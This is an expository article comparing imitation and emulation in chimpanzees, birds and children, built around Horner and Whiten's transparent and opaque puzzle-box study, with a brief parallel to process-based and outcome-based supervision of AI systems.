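# Copying the Method or Pursuing the Outcome: How Animals, People and AI Systems Learn from Demonstrations

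## What a learner can take from a demonstration

A learner can imitate a demonstration by reproducing the demonstrator's actions, or emulate it by reproducing the result and working out the means alone. Psychologists and biologists have compared imitation and emulation in apes, birds, children and adults, largely to find out why human cultures build up knowledge over generations while chimpanzee cultures, as far as anyone can tell, do not. People who train AI systems face a related choice between training a system to copy human work step by step and rewarding it for final results.

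A puzzle-box experiment illustrates the difference. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed the box to young chimpanzees and to children aged three and four. The box has a hole in the top, covered by a bolt, and a hole in the front, covered by a small door. A human demonstrator takes a metal stick, hits the bolt, removes it and pokes the stick into the top hole. Then the demonstrator opens the door, puts the stick into the front hole and pulls out a piece of food. A barrier inside the box stops the stick under the top hole, so the actions on the top don't help get the food.

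Someone watching could learn any of the following:

- where to act: the box, or the hole in its front, is worth attention
- what the objects do: the bolt comes out, the door opens, the stick reaches the food
- the end state: the food can end up outside the box
- the demonstrator's goal: this person wants the food
- the order of the steps: top first, then front
- the exact movements: how the demonstrator grips the stick and turns the wrist

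An observer can learn some of these things without the others. For example, an observer who noticed only the front hole might fiddle with it and find the food by chance, while one who memorised the whole sequence would reliably get the food but would also waste effort on the top each time.

### Imitation, emulation and mere attention

Imitation is learning from a demonstration by reproducing the demonstrator's actions or method. Some researchers define it more narrowly. In *Imitation*, Heyes says a learner imitates only if it copies the form of a body movement, meaning how parts of the body move relative to one another. In Heyes's example, a baboon watches another pick up a stick with its whole hand. If the watcher then picks up a stick with its fingertips, it is very unlikely to be imitating, even if it chose the same stick.

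On that strict reading, a child who pokes the stick into the top hole has not shown imitation, because the child may have copied the path of the stick and ignored the arm. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* raises the same problem with research on overimitation, the copying of steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result. Those studies traditionally record whether participants repeat the useless steps, with little attention to whether they copy the body movements. The broader sense of imitation is more useful for a comparison that includes machines, because a language model has no body with which to copy movements.

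In emulation, a learner reproduces the result of a demonstration but works out its own way to achieve it. Goffin cockatoos, a species of Indonesian parrot, did this in *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* (Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues, 2014). A bird named Figaro demonstrated how to rake a piece of cashew out of a wire-fronted box with a thin strip of wood. Three of the six birds that watched him learned to get the nut out, but instead of raking, all three kept the strip on the floor and flicked the nut out sideways with a quick levering movement. The box's smooth floor and the wide gaps at the bottom of its wire front made flicking easy. Figaro had invented raking in a setting with a rough wooden floor and narrower gaps, and he kept raking in the new one.

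The term "emulation" covers several kinds of learning. In *end-state emulation*, the learner sees that the food can come out of the box and tries to get it out by any means. Pictures of the box before and after might be enough to teach this. In *object movement re-enactment*, the learner copies how the objects move, such as the bolt sliding, the door rising and the stick going in. This is close to imitation. When one person copies the arc of a hammer that another person swings, it is hard to say whether they are copying the movement of the hammer or of the arm.

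An affordance is an action that an object makes possible, and *affordance learning* means learning about affordances by watching. A learner who knows that the stick is long enough to reach down a tube can use that knowledge on another box or for another purpose. Researchers can therefore test for affordance learning by changing the task.

In *goal emulation*, the learner infers what the demonstrator wanted and plans its own way to achieve it. The goal and the result are usually the same, so the best evidence for goal emulation comes from demonstrations that fail. Carpenter and Call, in *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, describe an experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try to pull a dumbbell apart while the adult's hands kept slipping off the ends. The infants pulled it apart as often as infants who had seen the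 adult succeed. They could not have copied a result they had never seen, which suggests that they understood what the adult was trying to do. A later experiment by Huang, Heyes and Charman weakened that interpretation. Young children who saw only how the objects started and finished, with the adult's attempts hidden, did as well as children who had watched the attempts. Perhaps children can tell what to do with a two-part toy by looking at it.

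Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010) point out in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* that an emulator can use actions as clues to the demonstrator's goal and then forget their details. They treat goal emulation as a mixture of copying goals and copying results, because most goals involve some change in the environment.

A demonstration can also help an observer who learns nothing about methods, results or goals. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) describes how an animal that finds food attracts others to the place (local enhancement) or to a cue that goes with the food (stimulus enhancement). If a demonstrator draws a chimpanzee's attention to the front of the puzzle box, the chimpanzee may solve it sooner than one left alone with the box, only because it tries things in the right spot. Experimenters have to rule this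 out before they can claim imitation or emulation.

"Emulation" has several meanings because researchers kept finding new uses for the word. The developmental psychologist David Wood introduced it in the late 1980s to describe children who achieve the same result as a demonstrator by a method they devised themselves. In 1990 Michael Tomasello, who studies apes and children, applied it to chimpanzees that had learned from a demonstrator to rake in food with a stick but had not copied the demonstrator's technique. According to Horner and Whiten, the term first meant copying results, later came to include learning affordances and causal relationships, and then split into subtypes.

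Researchers still disagree about whether an emulator has to understand goals. According to *The direct perception hypothesis*, the original idea of emulation left goals out, because an observer can reproduce a result after seeing only the result. In a mailing-list message that Cole (1997) forwarded as *from Tomasello*, Tomasello doubted that emulation was social learning "except in a broad sense". In his example, a chimpanzee mother rolls over a log and finds insects, and her child then does the same. The child would have learned the same thing if the wind had rolled the log.

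Carpenter and Call suggest setting the labels aside and asking which information an observer used: actions, results, goals, or the context in which the demonstrator acted. In their scheme, an observer uses only the result in emulation, only the goal in goal emulation, and the action, result and goal together in full imitative learning. They also note that the same observer can use different information in different tasks, or even in different trials of one task. If so, it makes little sense to call a whole species "imitators" or "emulators".

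### A policy, a goal and a causal model

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has terms that apply to both animals and machines. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each situation, such as lifting the door if it is shut and putting the stick in if it is open. A goal defines what counts as success, and a reward measures success as a number. A causal model links actions to results: lifting the door exposes a hole, and poking the top changes nothing. *Representational Exchange in Human Social Learning* (2022) uses these terms to arrange the forms of human social learning, from copying a policy without any causal insight to inferring what the demonstrator believes and finds rewarding.

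Observers can see movements and end states. They cannot see intentions or causes, as *What's Special about Human Imitation?* notes, and have to infer them. Uchiyama, Tennie and Wu, in *Model-Based Assimilation Transmits and Recombines World Models*, write the difference as a set of short formulas. An observer who copies makes its own chance of taking an action proportional to the demonstrator's:

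P(own action) ∝ P(demonstrator's action)

The formula contains nothing about boxes or food. An observer who infers a goal has to weigh each candidate goal by how well it explains what the demonstrator did, and by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose the observer initially thinks the demonstrator is equally likely to want the food or to just enjoy making a noise. Someone who wants the food would open the front door nine times in ten, and someone who enjoys the noise would open it only one time in ten. Once the demonstrator opens the front door, the odds are nine to one that the demonstrator wants the food.

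The problem gets harder if the observer does not know what the demonstrator believes, because then beliefs and rewards have to be inferred together:

P(beliefs, reward | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, reward) × P(beliefs, reward)

The demonstrator may poke into the top hole because they want the food and wrongly think that poking helps, or because they like poking things and know that it doesn't help. Both explanations fit the poke equally well. To tell which is true, the observer needs prior expectations about people or observations of the demonstrator in other situations.

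Imitation gives the learner a policy it can use without a causal model, whereas a goal learned through emulation is of little use until the learner has such a model to plan with. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, describe the resulting trade-off: imitation takes little effort because it needs no causal model, but a copied action may work only in a narrow range of circumstances.

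Copying a choice between two buttons takes almost no effort, but copying a bow or a facial expression is harder because the imitator sees the model's movement from outside and can only feel its own. Heyes points out that emulation avoids this problem, since the learner can adjust the objects until they look right.

Nor does a learner who copies have to end up with nothing but a policy. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated learners searching a small maze for rewards, with an expert present for the first ten rounds and absent for the next ten. Some learners mixed their own policy with a tendency to move towards the expert:

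policy = (1 − ω) × own policy + ω × move towards the expert

Here ω, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner follows the expert. None of these learners tried to work out what the expert wanted or knew. After the expert left, followers without a causal model of the maze did worse than comparable learners that had never had an expert. Followers that had been building a causal model from their own experience kept improving. Following the expert had taken them through useful parts of the maze, and their models became more like the expert's than solitary learners' models did. These are simulations of a simple world, but they show that copying can help a learner build a causal model when it is able to build one.

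### Transparent tasks, opaque tasks and new settings

Horner and Whiten used two versions of their box, one with clear walls and one with opaque walls. The clear walls let an observer see the stick hitting a barrier under the top hole, but not the food, which sat in a black tube in both versions. A task is causally transparent when an observer can see which steps produce the result, and causally opaque when they cannot. Horner and Whiten reasoned that emulation should suit the clear box, where the observer can drop the useless steps, and that imitation should suit the opaque one, where any step might matter.

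How transparent a task is depends on what the observer already knows as well as on whether the mechanism is visible. A mechanic looking into a glass-sided engine would see causes that a toddler would miss.

When a setting changes, which parts of the observer's learning still apply depends on what changed. Researchers often say that emulation generalises better to new settings, but that claim is vague unless they specify the change.

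The tools or obstacles may differ from those in the demonstration. Carpenter and Call mention an observer whose stick bends more than the demonstrator's did, and another whose box lid gets stuck even though the observer copied every movement. In both cases, the copied policy doesn't achieve a goal that is still worth pursuing. Whether the learner recovers depends on its causal model, because someone who knows why the lid normally opens has some idea of what to try next.

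The learner may have different abilities from the demonstrator, or may not share the demonstrator's constraints. Tennie and colleagues gave chimpanzees a peanut that lay out of reach at the bottom of a narrow tube. Some of them watched a human pour in water from a bottle until the peanut floated up. The chimpanzees had no bottle, so they could not copy the pouring, but they could get the same result by carrying water in their mouths and spitting it into the tube. The demonstrations led more of them to spit.

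Carpenter and Call describe the opposite case, from an experiment by Gergely and collaborators. An adult switched on a light by touching it with her head. Fourteen-month-old infants copied this odd movement more often when her hands had been free than when she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders. Holding the blanket gave her a reason to use her head that did not apply to the infants.

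Emulation doesn't always transfer to new situations better than imitation, because the goal itself may change. Keßler and colleagues tested some of their simulated learners by swapping two rewards in the maze, and others by shifting the starting points. The expert's goal is still worth pursuing from a new starting point, but after a swap, a learner that heads for the expert's old target will go to the wrong place, even if it plans the route perfectly.

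The same thing happens when demonstrator and learner want different things. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* considers an observer who watches other people choose between slot machines. Pure imitation works if they share the observer's tastes but fails "abjectly" if their tastes are opposed, because the observer then picks the machines that pay out what it likes least. Adopting their goal would be no better. An observer who already knows the other people's tastes can instead learn about the machines from their choices, inferring what each one pays out, and then choose according to its own tastes.

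### Supervising outcomes and supervising processes

People who train AI systems also decide whether to teach the method or the outcome. Outcome-based supervision trains a system on judgments or measurements of final results, such as whether an answer is correct. Process-based supervision trains it on judgments of how it does the work, without rewarding the results that follow.

Process-based and outcome-based supervision only loosely parallel imitation and emulation. The nearest machine counterpart of imitation is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation, whereas a process-based supervisor can approve of a method that nobody has demonstrated. But a chimpanzee at a puzzle box and a company training a language model face much the same practical question of when reproducing the process works better than pursuing the apparent outcome.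 The chimpanzee has to guess the demonstrator's goal from what it sees and may guess wrong, and a trainer who rewards results may choose the wrong thing to measure.

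## Experiments that separate copying actions from copying results

### Raking in food

The case for calling chimpanzees emulators began with *Observational learning of tool-use by young chimpanzees* (Tomasello, Davis-Dasilva and colleagues, 1987). The researchers gave a T-shaped stick to chimpanzees aged four to six and eight to nine and placed food where they could reach it only with the stick. Some of the chimpanzees watched an adult rake the food in, while others spent time with the adult but saw no raking. The older chimpanzees did not learn to use the tool. Among the younger ones, those that had watched learned much more readily, but none copied the adult's precise technique.

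Both groups of younger chimpanzees handled the stick, but only those that had seen it in use pulled in food with it. The demonstration therefore did more than draw their attention to the stick.

Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello added a second method in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees* (1993). A person showed some observers one way to use a rake and showed others a different way. Two-year-old children used the rake the way they had seen. Chimpanzees used it the same way whichever way they had seen, but they did better than chimpanzees that had watched nobody.

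To show emulation, an experimenter needs evidence that observers benefit from seeing the result in particular. Failure to copy the method is not enough, because it has several possible explanations. A chimpanzee that ignores the demonstrated technique may have learned what a rake does to food, which would be emulation. But it may have learned only that rakes are worth playing with and found out the rest by trial and error. It may also have noticed the technique but been unable to perform it, or already had one it preferred.

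*Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (Call, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2005) cites an earlier experiment in which orangutans could see a demonstrator handling one end of a tool, but not what the tool did to the food. Afterwards they behaved just like orangutans that had seen no demonstration.

### Two actions usually cause two movements

In a two-action test, different groups see different methods of reaching the same result. Observers who imitate should favour the method their demonstrator used, while observers who care only about getting the food should show no such preference. In the 1993 rake study, a test of this kind, the chimpanzees showed no preference.

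In other two-action tests, chimpanzees did copy their demonstrator's method. Andrew Whiten, a psychologist at the University of St Andrews, and his collaborators built a device in which a block stopped food from coming down a chute. One trained chimpanzee used a stick to lift the block by a bar attached to it. Another, in a different group, poked the stick through a hole to push against the block. Each technique then spread mainly in the group where it had been demonstrated. Chimpanzees in a third group that saw no demonstration failed to get the food.

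This looks like imitation, but the two actions also moved the block in different ways. An observer that wanted to make the block rise the way it had seen it rise would have to use the stick as a lever. It would then seem to have copied the demonstrator's action even if it had ignored the demonstrator's arm. Tennie and colleagues suggest that "two-actions/two-results task" would be a more accurate name.

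Whiten's group had faced the same objection to an earlier study, in which some chimpanzees copied a person who twisted a bolt before removing it, although the bolt could be removed without twisting. Tomasello replied that the chimpanzees might have learned only that the bolt could twist.

Experimenters have tried three ways to separate copying actions from copying results. They can show an object moving without anyone moving it, show an action that has no effect, or show a result that the observer must reach by a different action.

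### Doors that move by themselves

In a ghost condition, the apparatus moves with no visible agent. An observer who copies the movements of objects should learn as much from this as from a live demonstration, but one who copies actions has nothing to copy.

Lydia Hopper, working with Whiten, first tried this with a device that chimpanzees could operate by lifting or poking. The chimpanzees learned from another chimpanzee but not from the ghost display. Hopper then tried a simpler task, sliding a small screen aside to get food. According to the University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees and children* (2008), the study included 40 chimpanzees and 40 children aged three and four. Some watched a companion slide the screen, while others saw it slide by itself, either with another individual present or alone.

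This time the chimpanzees did learn something from the ghost display. *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning* notes that all eight chimpanzees and all eight children in one ghost condition opened the door at least once, whereas no squirrel monkey did. The door could slide either way, so they could open it without copying the direction they had seen. Chimpanzees tended to match that direction only on their first try, and only when another chimpanzee had been in the room during the ghost display. Over repeated trials, they kept to it only if a live group-mate had demonstrated it, whereas children did so without a live model.

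Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Push or pull*, tested all four species of great ape and children aged one to two with a box whose door could swing in or out. Either a demonstrator pushed or pulled the door, or the door moved by itself in a "ghost" demonstration. Most of the apes opened the box, but neither kind of demonstration affected which way they moved the door. Eighteen-month-olds followed the demonstrator's action, and two-year-olds followed both kinds of demonstration. Most apes also opened the box without any demonstration, so they may not have needed the information.

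Researchers disagree about what the ghost results mean. Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues (2009) argue in *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* that they are evidence against emulation. An emulator should copy what objects do, and chimpanzees mostly failed to do that when they had no chimpanzee to watch. On this view, chimpanzees sometimes emulate but imitate more than researchers had believed.

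Tennie's group points out that a ghost condition removes more than the action. The observer sees no one whose goal it could infer, and often has no companion nearby to put it at ease. A chimpanzee might well be an emulator but copy results only when another animal seems to be pursuing them, in which case it would fail the ghost test. The ghost studies can't rule this out, so they are weak evidence for imitation. Some monkeys do learn without a visible agent. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition*, macaques learned from a computer's choices when the experiment clearly linked those choices to the monkeys' own rewards.

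### Finished results and failed attempts

An experimenter can also show an observer only the finished result, without the actions that produced it. Call and colleagues compared this with several other kinds of demonstration. They used a plastic tube that a chimpanzee could open by pulling a cap off one end or by breaking the tube in the middle.

Researchers divided 50 chimpanzees into four groups. The first group watched another chimpanzee open two tubes, and the second found two open tubes lying in a cage. The third watched a chimpanzee struggle with a tube that the researchers had secretly made impossible to open, and the fourth saw nothing beforehand. Watching the successful attempts should have helped both imitators and emulators, watching the failed attempts should have helped imitators, and finding the open tubes should have helped emulators.

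Most chimpanzees opened the tube even if they had seen nothing, so the overall success rates were of little use, but where they opened it was more informative. Those that had found open tubes tended to open their own in the same place. Those that had watched a failed attempt tended to open theirs in the other place, breaking the middle if the demonstrator had tugged at the caps in vain. They had apparently learned from the failure which part would not open. Of the ten that succeeded after a full demonstration, only two used the demonstrator's action, and only one of eight did so after a failed attempt, which is about as often as expected by chance.

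Forty-eight children, on average two and a half years old, took the same test with an adult demonstrator. She added unnecessary flourishes, such as twisting the cap with large wrist movements when a simple pull would have worked. Children opened the tube more often after watching her, whether she succeeded or failed, than after finding open tubes or seeing nothing. Of the 15 children who tried bending or twisting the tube after watching her, 14 used the action they had seen.

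The children were probably copying the adult's hand and not the spinning of the cap, because they also copied her when the glued tube stayed shut. But they went on to do what she had tried and failed to do, as Meltzoff's infants did with the dumbbell, so they were not copying blindly.

The comparison between the species was not quite fair, because the children watched an adult repeat one exaggerated movement five times, while the chimpanzees watched other chimpanzees, which tried different actions once the usual one had failed. Only one child broke a tube in the middle. The others seemed reluctant to damage it, so it is hard to say how much they cared about reproducing results.

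Seeing only a finished result may also give too little help with a hard problem. In an earlier study of the floating peanut task, chimpanzees did no better when the tube already contained some water. Tennie and colleagues showed the whole process instead.

All of the chimpanzees had failed the task before seeing a demonstration, including those new to it. Thirteen watched another chimpanzee spit water into the tube, and five then got the nut. Fourteen watched a person pour water from a bottle while a companion chimpanzee waited to take the nut, and three succeeded. Both groups improved significantly on their earlier trials but did not differ significantly from each other.

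The three successes in the bottle group are good evidence for emulation. The lack of a detected difference between the groups is less convincing, because with success rates of 38% and 21% in groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from seeing the spitting.

### Gestures that move nothing

If an action moves no objects, nobody can reproduce it by copying how the objects moved. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, used this idea at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They trained a dominant male, Mawa, to turn round, stand on all fours and press his back against a wooden board. The board did nothing; an experimenter watched Mawa and signalled to a colleague, who released a peanut by remote control. The board was unfamiliar, but chimpanzees already present their backs to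 one another in this way.

Eight chimpanzees had the chance to see Mawa do this up to 30 times. Seven others saw a female receive peanuts for doing nothing in particular. Only Baluku, an eight-year-old male, reliably copied Mawa. He started after three demonstrations, glancing back at the board as he pressed, and in later tests he earned all eight available peanuts. When Mawa presented his back to a person to beg for food, Baluku copied him again, but six other chimpanzees did not.

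The researchers then taught Mawa a new gesture they named "chimpanzee praying". Baluku never copied it over three further studies, with as many as 170 demonstrations. Neither did two other chimpanzees that joined him for the last study.

The researchers distinguish between using a familiar action in a new setting, as Baluku did, and learning an action that is new to the animal. Learning new actions matters more for culture because it expands what an animal can do. But the evidence that chimpanzees can only reuse familiar actions comes largely from one chimpanzee. The others may have been unable to copy Mawa, or they may have seen no point in pressing their backs against a board.

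Some birds copy arbitrary gestures. In *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans* (2025), macaws watched another macaw make such gestures in response to a person's hand signals. The watching birds copied the movements with the same body parts, although nobody had trained them to imitate.

Training can deal with the problem of motivation. In "do as I do" training, a trainer rewards an animal for copying a few actions on command, then tests it on others. *Do as I do imitation in a steller sea lion Eumetopias jubatus* (2025) used this method with a sea lion named Hama, who learned to copy three actions. The researchers tested her on seven more that she could already perform but had never learned to copy, and on completely new actions. They also ran trials with no demonstration to check that she wasn't just repeating her favourites.

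Apes that people have raised or trained extensively can sometimes copy gestures too, though much less accurately than humans, and more often when the action is directed at an object or a part of the body. This is evidence against the claim that apes cannot copy actions, but they may only be reusing familiar ones. The primatologists Byrne and Tanner studied a nursery-raised gorilla whose behaviour they had recorded almost completely beforehand. Every action she seemed to copy was already in her repertoire. They suggest that apes respond to a demonstration with whichever of their own actions most resembles it. Few studies have such thorough records, so other reports of apes copying new actions could have the same explanation.

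### Passing a method along a chain

Whiten's group also asked whether chimpanzees copy accurately enough to keep a tradition going. In a diffusion chain, one animal watches a trained model and then becomes the model for the next. In *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains* (2006), Horner, Whiten and colleagues used a box with a small door that chimpanzees could either lift or slide to the right. They trained one chimpanzee to lift the door and another, in a different group, to slide it.

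Lifting the door passed along a chain of six chimpanzees, and sliding it passed along a chain of five. When tested alone, every chimpanzee in the two chains used only the method it had watched. One member of the sliding chain lifted the door once while acting as a model, but the chimpanzee watching her then slid it every time. Two chains of eight children each were equally consistent.

Both methods were easy enough to discover. Of six chimpanzees that saw no model, two lifted the door, one slid it and three failed. A female in the lifting group pushed her model aside without watching and then found the sliding method by herself. It is impressive that the method stayed the same despite so many chances for it to change.

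The chains show that copying of some kind can preserve a method, but they don't show whether the chimpanzees copied actions or results, because a lifted door and a sliding door move differently. If the copying was emulation, then emulation can sustain a simple tradition, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

### Do untrained apes copy actions at all?

Whiten's side relies on many findings taken together. Chimpanzees keep to the method they have seen even when another would work, and they often learn more from a live model than from a "ghost" display, in which the apparatus moves by itself. *The pervasive role of social learning in primate lifetime development* (Whiten and van de Waal, 2018) also describes wild and captive monkeys picking up their group's techniques. One Japanese macaque changed the way she removed louse eggs from hair while grooming, and her daughters and granddaughters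 soon changed too. Both techniques removed the eggs, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the younger monkeys copied her hand movements.

Tennie's side replies that tests with two methods are too easy to show anything special about apes. Pigeons, capuchins, vervet monkeys and even reptiles have passed them, according to *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees*. When experimenters remove the physical results, most untrained chimpanzees stop copying. A 2025 commentary, *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, similarly argues that chimpanzees learn from others what a tool does, but work out how to grip it or strike with it by trial and error.

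*The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures* (Tennie, Bandini and colleagues, 2020) develops this into a general account of ape culture. A species' zone of latent solutions is the set of behaviours that its members could invent alone under the right conditions. On this account, watching others makes an ape more likely to reinvent a behaviour, by showing it where to look or what is possible, but does not teach it know-how that it could not have invented alone.

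A skill that apes can learn from others but never invent would count against this account, and nut-cracking was a candidate. Koops and colleagues gave wild chimpanzees from a community that does not crack nuts access to nuts, stones and already cracked nuts for more than a year. About 20 chimpanzees visited, and none learned to crack a nut. Critics replied that the chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts. Nobody had shown them how to crack one, so the study also did not test whether they could learn by watching.

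van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, supplied the missing demonstration. They gave two groups at a Zambian sanctuary, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and let the drawer go back. The box then released some peanuts.

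In three months, no chimpanzee solved the box. They were interested, and each group once broke the lid off and ate the peanuts inside. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and the caretakers, who checked only irregularly, never found a ball inside. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned to work the box, each after being close by for at least nine successful attempts.

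A statistical analysis of which chimpanzees had watched which others, and the order in which they learned, also gave evidence of social learning. At the low end of the estimates, an average chimpanzee that had seen ten successes would learn about 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none.

The comparison between the two phases has weaknesses. For the second phase, the researchers moved the box to the mesh of the chimpanzees' indoor building, and a person delivered the peanuts. No group used the box in its new position without a trained model, so the move may have helped the chimpanzees learn. Thieves also took most of the video from the first phase, which makes it difficult to check how close the chimpanzees had come to solving the box unaided. But these problems cannot as easily account for the link between watching and learning within the second phase.

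Demonstrations don't always help. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn*, from late 2023, four adult chimpanzees failed to learn to make or use sharp stone tools under six social-learning conditions. Four animals are too few to support strong conclusions about the species, and age may matter, since the successful chimpanzees in the peanut task were younger than the others.

The Zambian experiment is the best evidence so far that untrained chimpanzees can acquire a skill from others that they are unlikely to invent. It does not show that they imitated. Van Leeuwen and colleagues trained both demonstrators in the same method, and they leave open exactly what the observers copied. A chimpanzee that had learned only that balls go into the open drawer could have worked out for itself how to hold the drawer and drop the ball in.

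## The transparent and opaque puzzle box

By the early 2000s, chimpanzees had copied demonstrators closely in some experiments and hardly at all in others, and Horner and Whiten suspected that the difference came from the tasks. A chimpanzee watching someone rake in food can see how the rake moves the food. With the locked boxes that Whiten's group had used when it found copying, it is harder to see how removing a bolt helps. Horner and Whiten therefore tested the same chimpanzees on both the clear and the opaque version of their puzzle box, expecting emulation with the clear box and imitation with the opaque one.

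The design also answered Richard Byrne's complaint that researchers were diagnosing emulation by default, whenever apes learned from a demonstration without copying it. If chimpanzees dropped useless steps only when they could see that the steps were useless, that would be positive evidence that they were using causal information.

### Two boxes, ten demonstrations

Twelve wild-born chimpanzees aged two to six, all living at the Ngamba Island sanctuary, took part. In both boxes, a barrier under the top hole made poking there useless. The researchers wrapped the food in black plastic and hid it in the dark tube so that the chimpanzees could not see or smell it, even in the clear box. Otherwise, a chimpanzee at the clear box could have ignored the demonstration and aimed for the food.

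Each chimpanzee sat beside the demonstrator or on the demonstrator's lap. It watched three demonstrations before its first try and one more before each of the next two. After a break of 20 to 30 minutes, it repeated the sequence with the other box. Six chimpanzees started with the opaque box and six with the clear one.

The researchers also included a two-action test. Half the chimpanzees saw the demonstrator push the bolt out and lift the door, and the other half saw the demonstrator drag the bolt out and slide the door. Before moving the bolt, the demonstrator always hit its opposite end three times, so the stick touched both ends and neither got all the attention.

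Sixteen children aged three and four, from nurseries in Scotland, took the same test with a cartoon sticker as the reward. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. She therefore told the children that they could do whatever they thought necessary and that she would not see it, and she left the room during each try. A hidden camera recorded them.

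### How often the stick went into the useless hole

Horner and Whiten counted how often the stick entered each hole and calculated the share of insertions that were useless:

useless share = top insertions ÷ (top insertions + front insertions)

A participant who put the stick into each hole once would score 50%. The median scores were:

| Participants | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% (opaque) | 6% (clear) |
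| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 0% (clear) | 8% (opaque) |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% (opaque) | 80% (clear) |
| Children, clear box first | 75% (clear) | 80% (opaque) |

The test statistics in the paper imply that all six chimpanzees in the first row had a lower useless share once the walls were clear. If the walls made no difference and each animal's share was equally likely to rise or fall, all six would change in the same direction only about 3% of the time.

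Practice alone cannot explain the drop, because the chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole from the beginning. The cleanest comparison is between the two groups' first boxes, before either group had touched the other version. Top-hole use was 59% with the opaque box and 0% with the clear one. This difference was present on the first try, so it must have come from watching.

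Horner and Whiten don't think the chimpanzees at the opaque box were emulating a different result, the stick hitting something inside. The stick hit the same barrier in the clear box, so chimpanzees emulating that result should have kept poking the top there too.

The children used the top hole about as much whether or not they could see that it led nowhere. They used it slightly more with the second box, whichever box that was. Horner and Whiten doubt that the children lacked the causal knowledge to skip the step, and suggest that the children may have seen all of the adult's actions as intentional.

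These percentages depend partly on how often the stick went into the front hole, so they are not the share of tries in which a participant copied the useless step. Three chimpanzees mashed the food into the bottom of the tube and could not lever it out. Repeated jabs at stuck food lower a chimpanzee's share of useless actions even if its interest in the top hasn't changed. The exact figures are therefore rough, but stuck food is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 59% against 0%, since the tube was the same in both boxes.

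### Rakes and barriers

Horner and Whiten's explanation assumes that the chimpanzees understood that a tool has to touch food to move it, and that a transparent barrier prevents that contact. The researchers tested each assumption separately with the same 12 animals.

A week after the box experiment, each chimpanzee chose between two rakes whose handles stuck through the bars of the room. One rake was touching a piece of food, or would touch it when pulled, and the other would miss. Over ten trials with different arrangements, the median chimpanzee chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and two made no mistakes. Scores did not improve during the test and if anything got worse, so the chimpanzees were probably not learning the rule as they went.

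After another week, the chimpanzees chose between two transparent boxes, each with a rake in front of it. In some trials, both boxes held banana, but a clear panel closed the front of one. In others, both boxes had panels, and one piece of banana lay outside its box. The researchers had scratched the panels slightly to make them visible. The chimpanzees' median score over eight trials was 75%, and three chose correctly every time.

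The chimpanzees could therefore have worked out that poking the top of the clear box was pointless. As Horner and Whiten acknowledge, this would not require a deeper theory of force or solidity. A rule such as "the stick must reach the food" would be enough. The tests also came after the box experiment, so they can't show exactly what each animal knew when it first watched the demonstrator.

### From clear walls to opaque ones

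The six chimpanzees that began with the clear box are the most interesting for the question of new settings. When they moved to the opaque box, they could no longer see the barrier, and they watched five more demonstrations that all included the useless step. Even so, their median useless share rose only to 8%. The median was 59% for chimpanzees that used the opaque box without prior experience of the clear one.

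Horner and Whiten suggest that the chimpanzees had learned how the clear box worked and applied this knowledge to the opaque one. If so, by emulating rather than imitating, they had learned which step to leave out, and could still omit it when they could no longer see that it was unnecessary. This worked because the two boxes were identical inside. If the opaque box had needed a poke through the top, the same knowledge would have misled them, and a chimpanzee that copied everything would have done better.

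The evidence for this transfer is only suggestive. The paper reports no significant increase in use of the top hole when the walls became opaque, but its statistics imply that three chimpanzees used it more and three did not change. Three changes, however large, are too few to reach significance with this test. The contrast between 8% and 59% is more persuasive, but it compares two groups of six, and the paper does not test it directly.

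Habit could also explain the result, because these chimpanzees had already practised going straight to the front before they saw the opaque box. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, chimpanzees practised a laborious way of getting a token out of a puzzle box until it was routine, then watched a high-ranking female use a quicker one. Few switched until the researchers made the old method much less efficient, and then most did. The chimpanzees at Horner and Whiten's box already had a quick, familiar method, so they had even less reason to change, whatever they remembered about the barrier.

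The other six chimpanzees stopped using the top hole when the walls became clear, even though their longer routine would still have worked. This counts somewhat against the habit explanation, since both groups had had the same three tries. But dropping a step saves effort while adding one takes more, so a habit might well hinder adding a step more than dropping one.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment could let chimpanzees watch demonstrations on the clear box without touching it, then give them the opaque one. They would have seen the barrier but had no chance to form a habit. If they still ignored the top hole, they would have to be using what they had seen.

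### Copying an action or learning where to act

Leaving out a useless step is different from being unable to copy the form of an action. Horner and Whiten's main measure records only which hole the stick entered. A chimpanzee that skipped the top hole would therefore count as an emulator, even if it copied the demonstrator's grip and wrist movements exactly at the front. One that poked the top hole every time would count as an imitator, even if it used a movement of its own.

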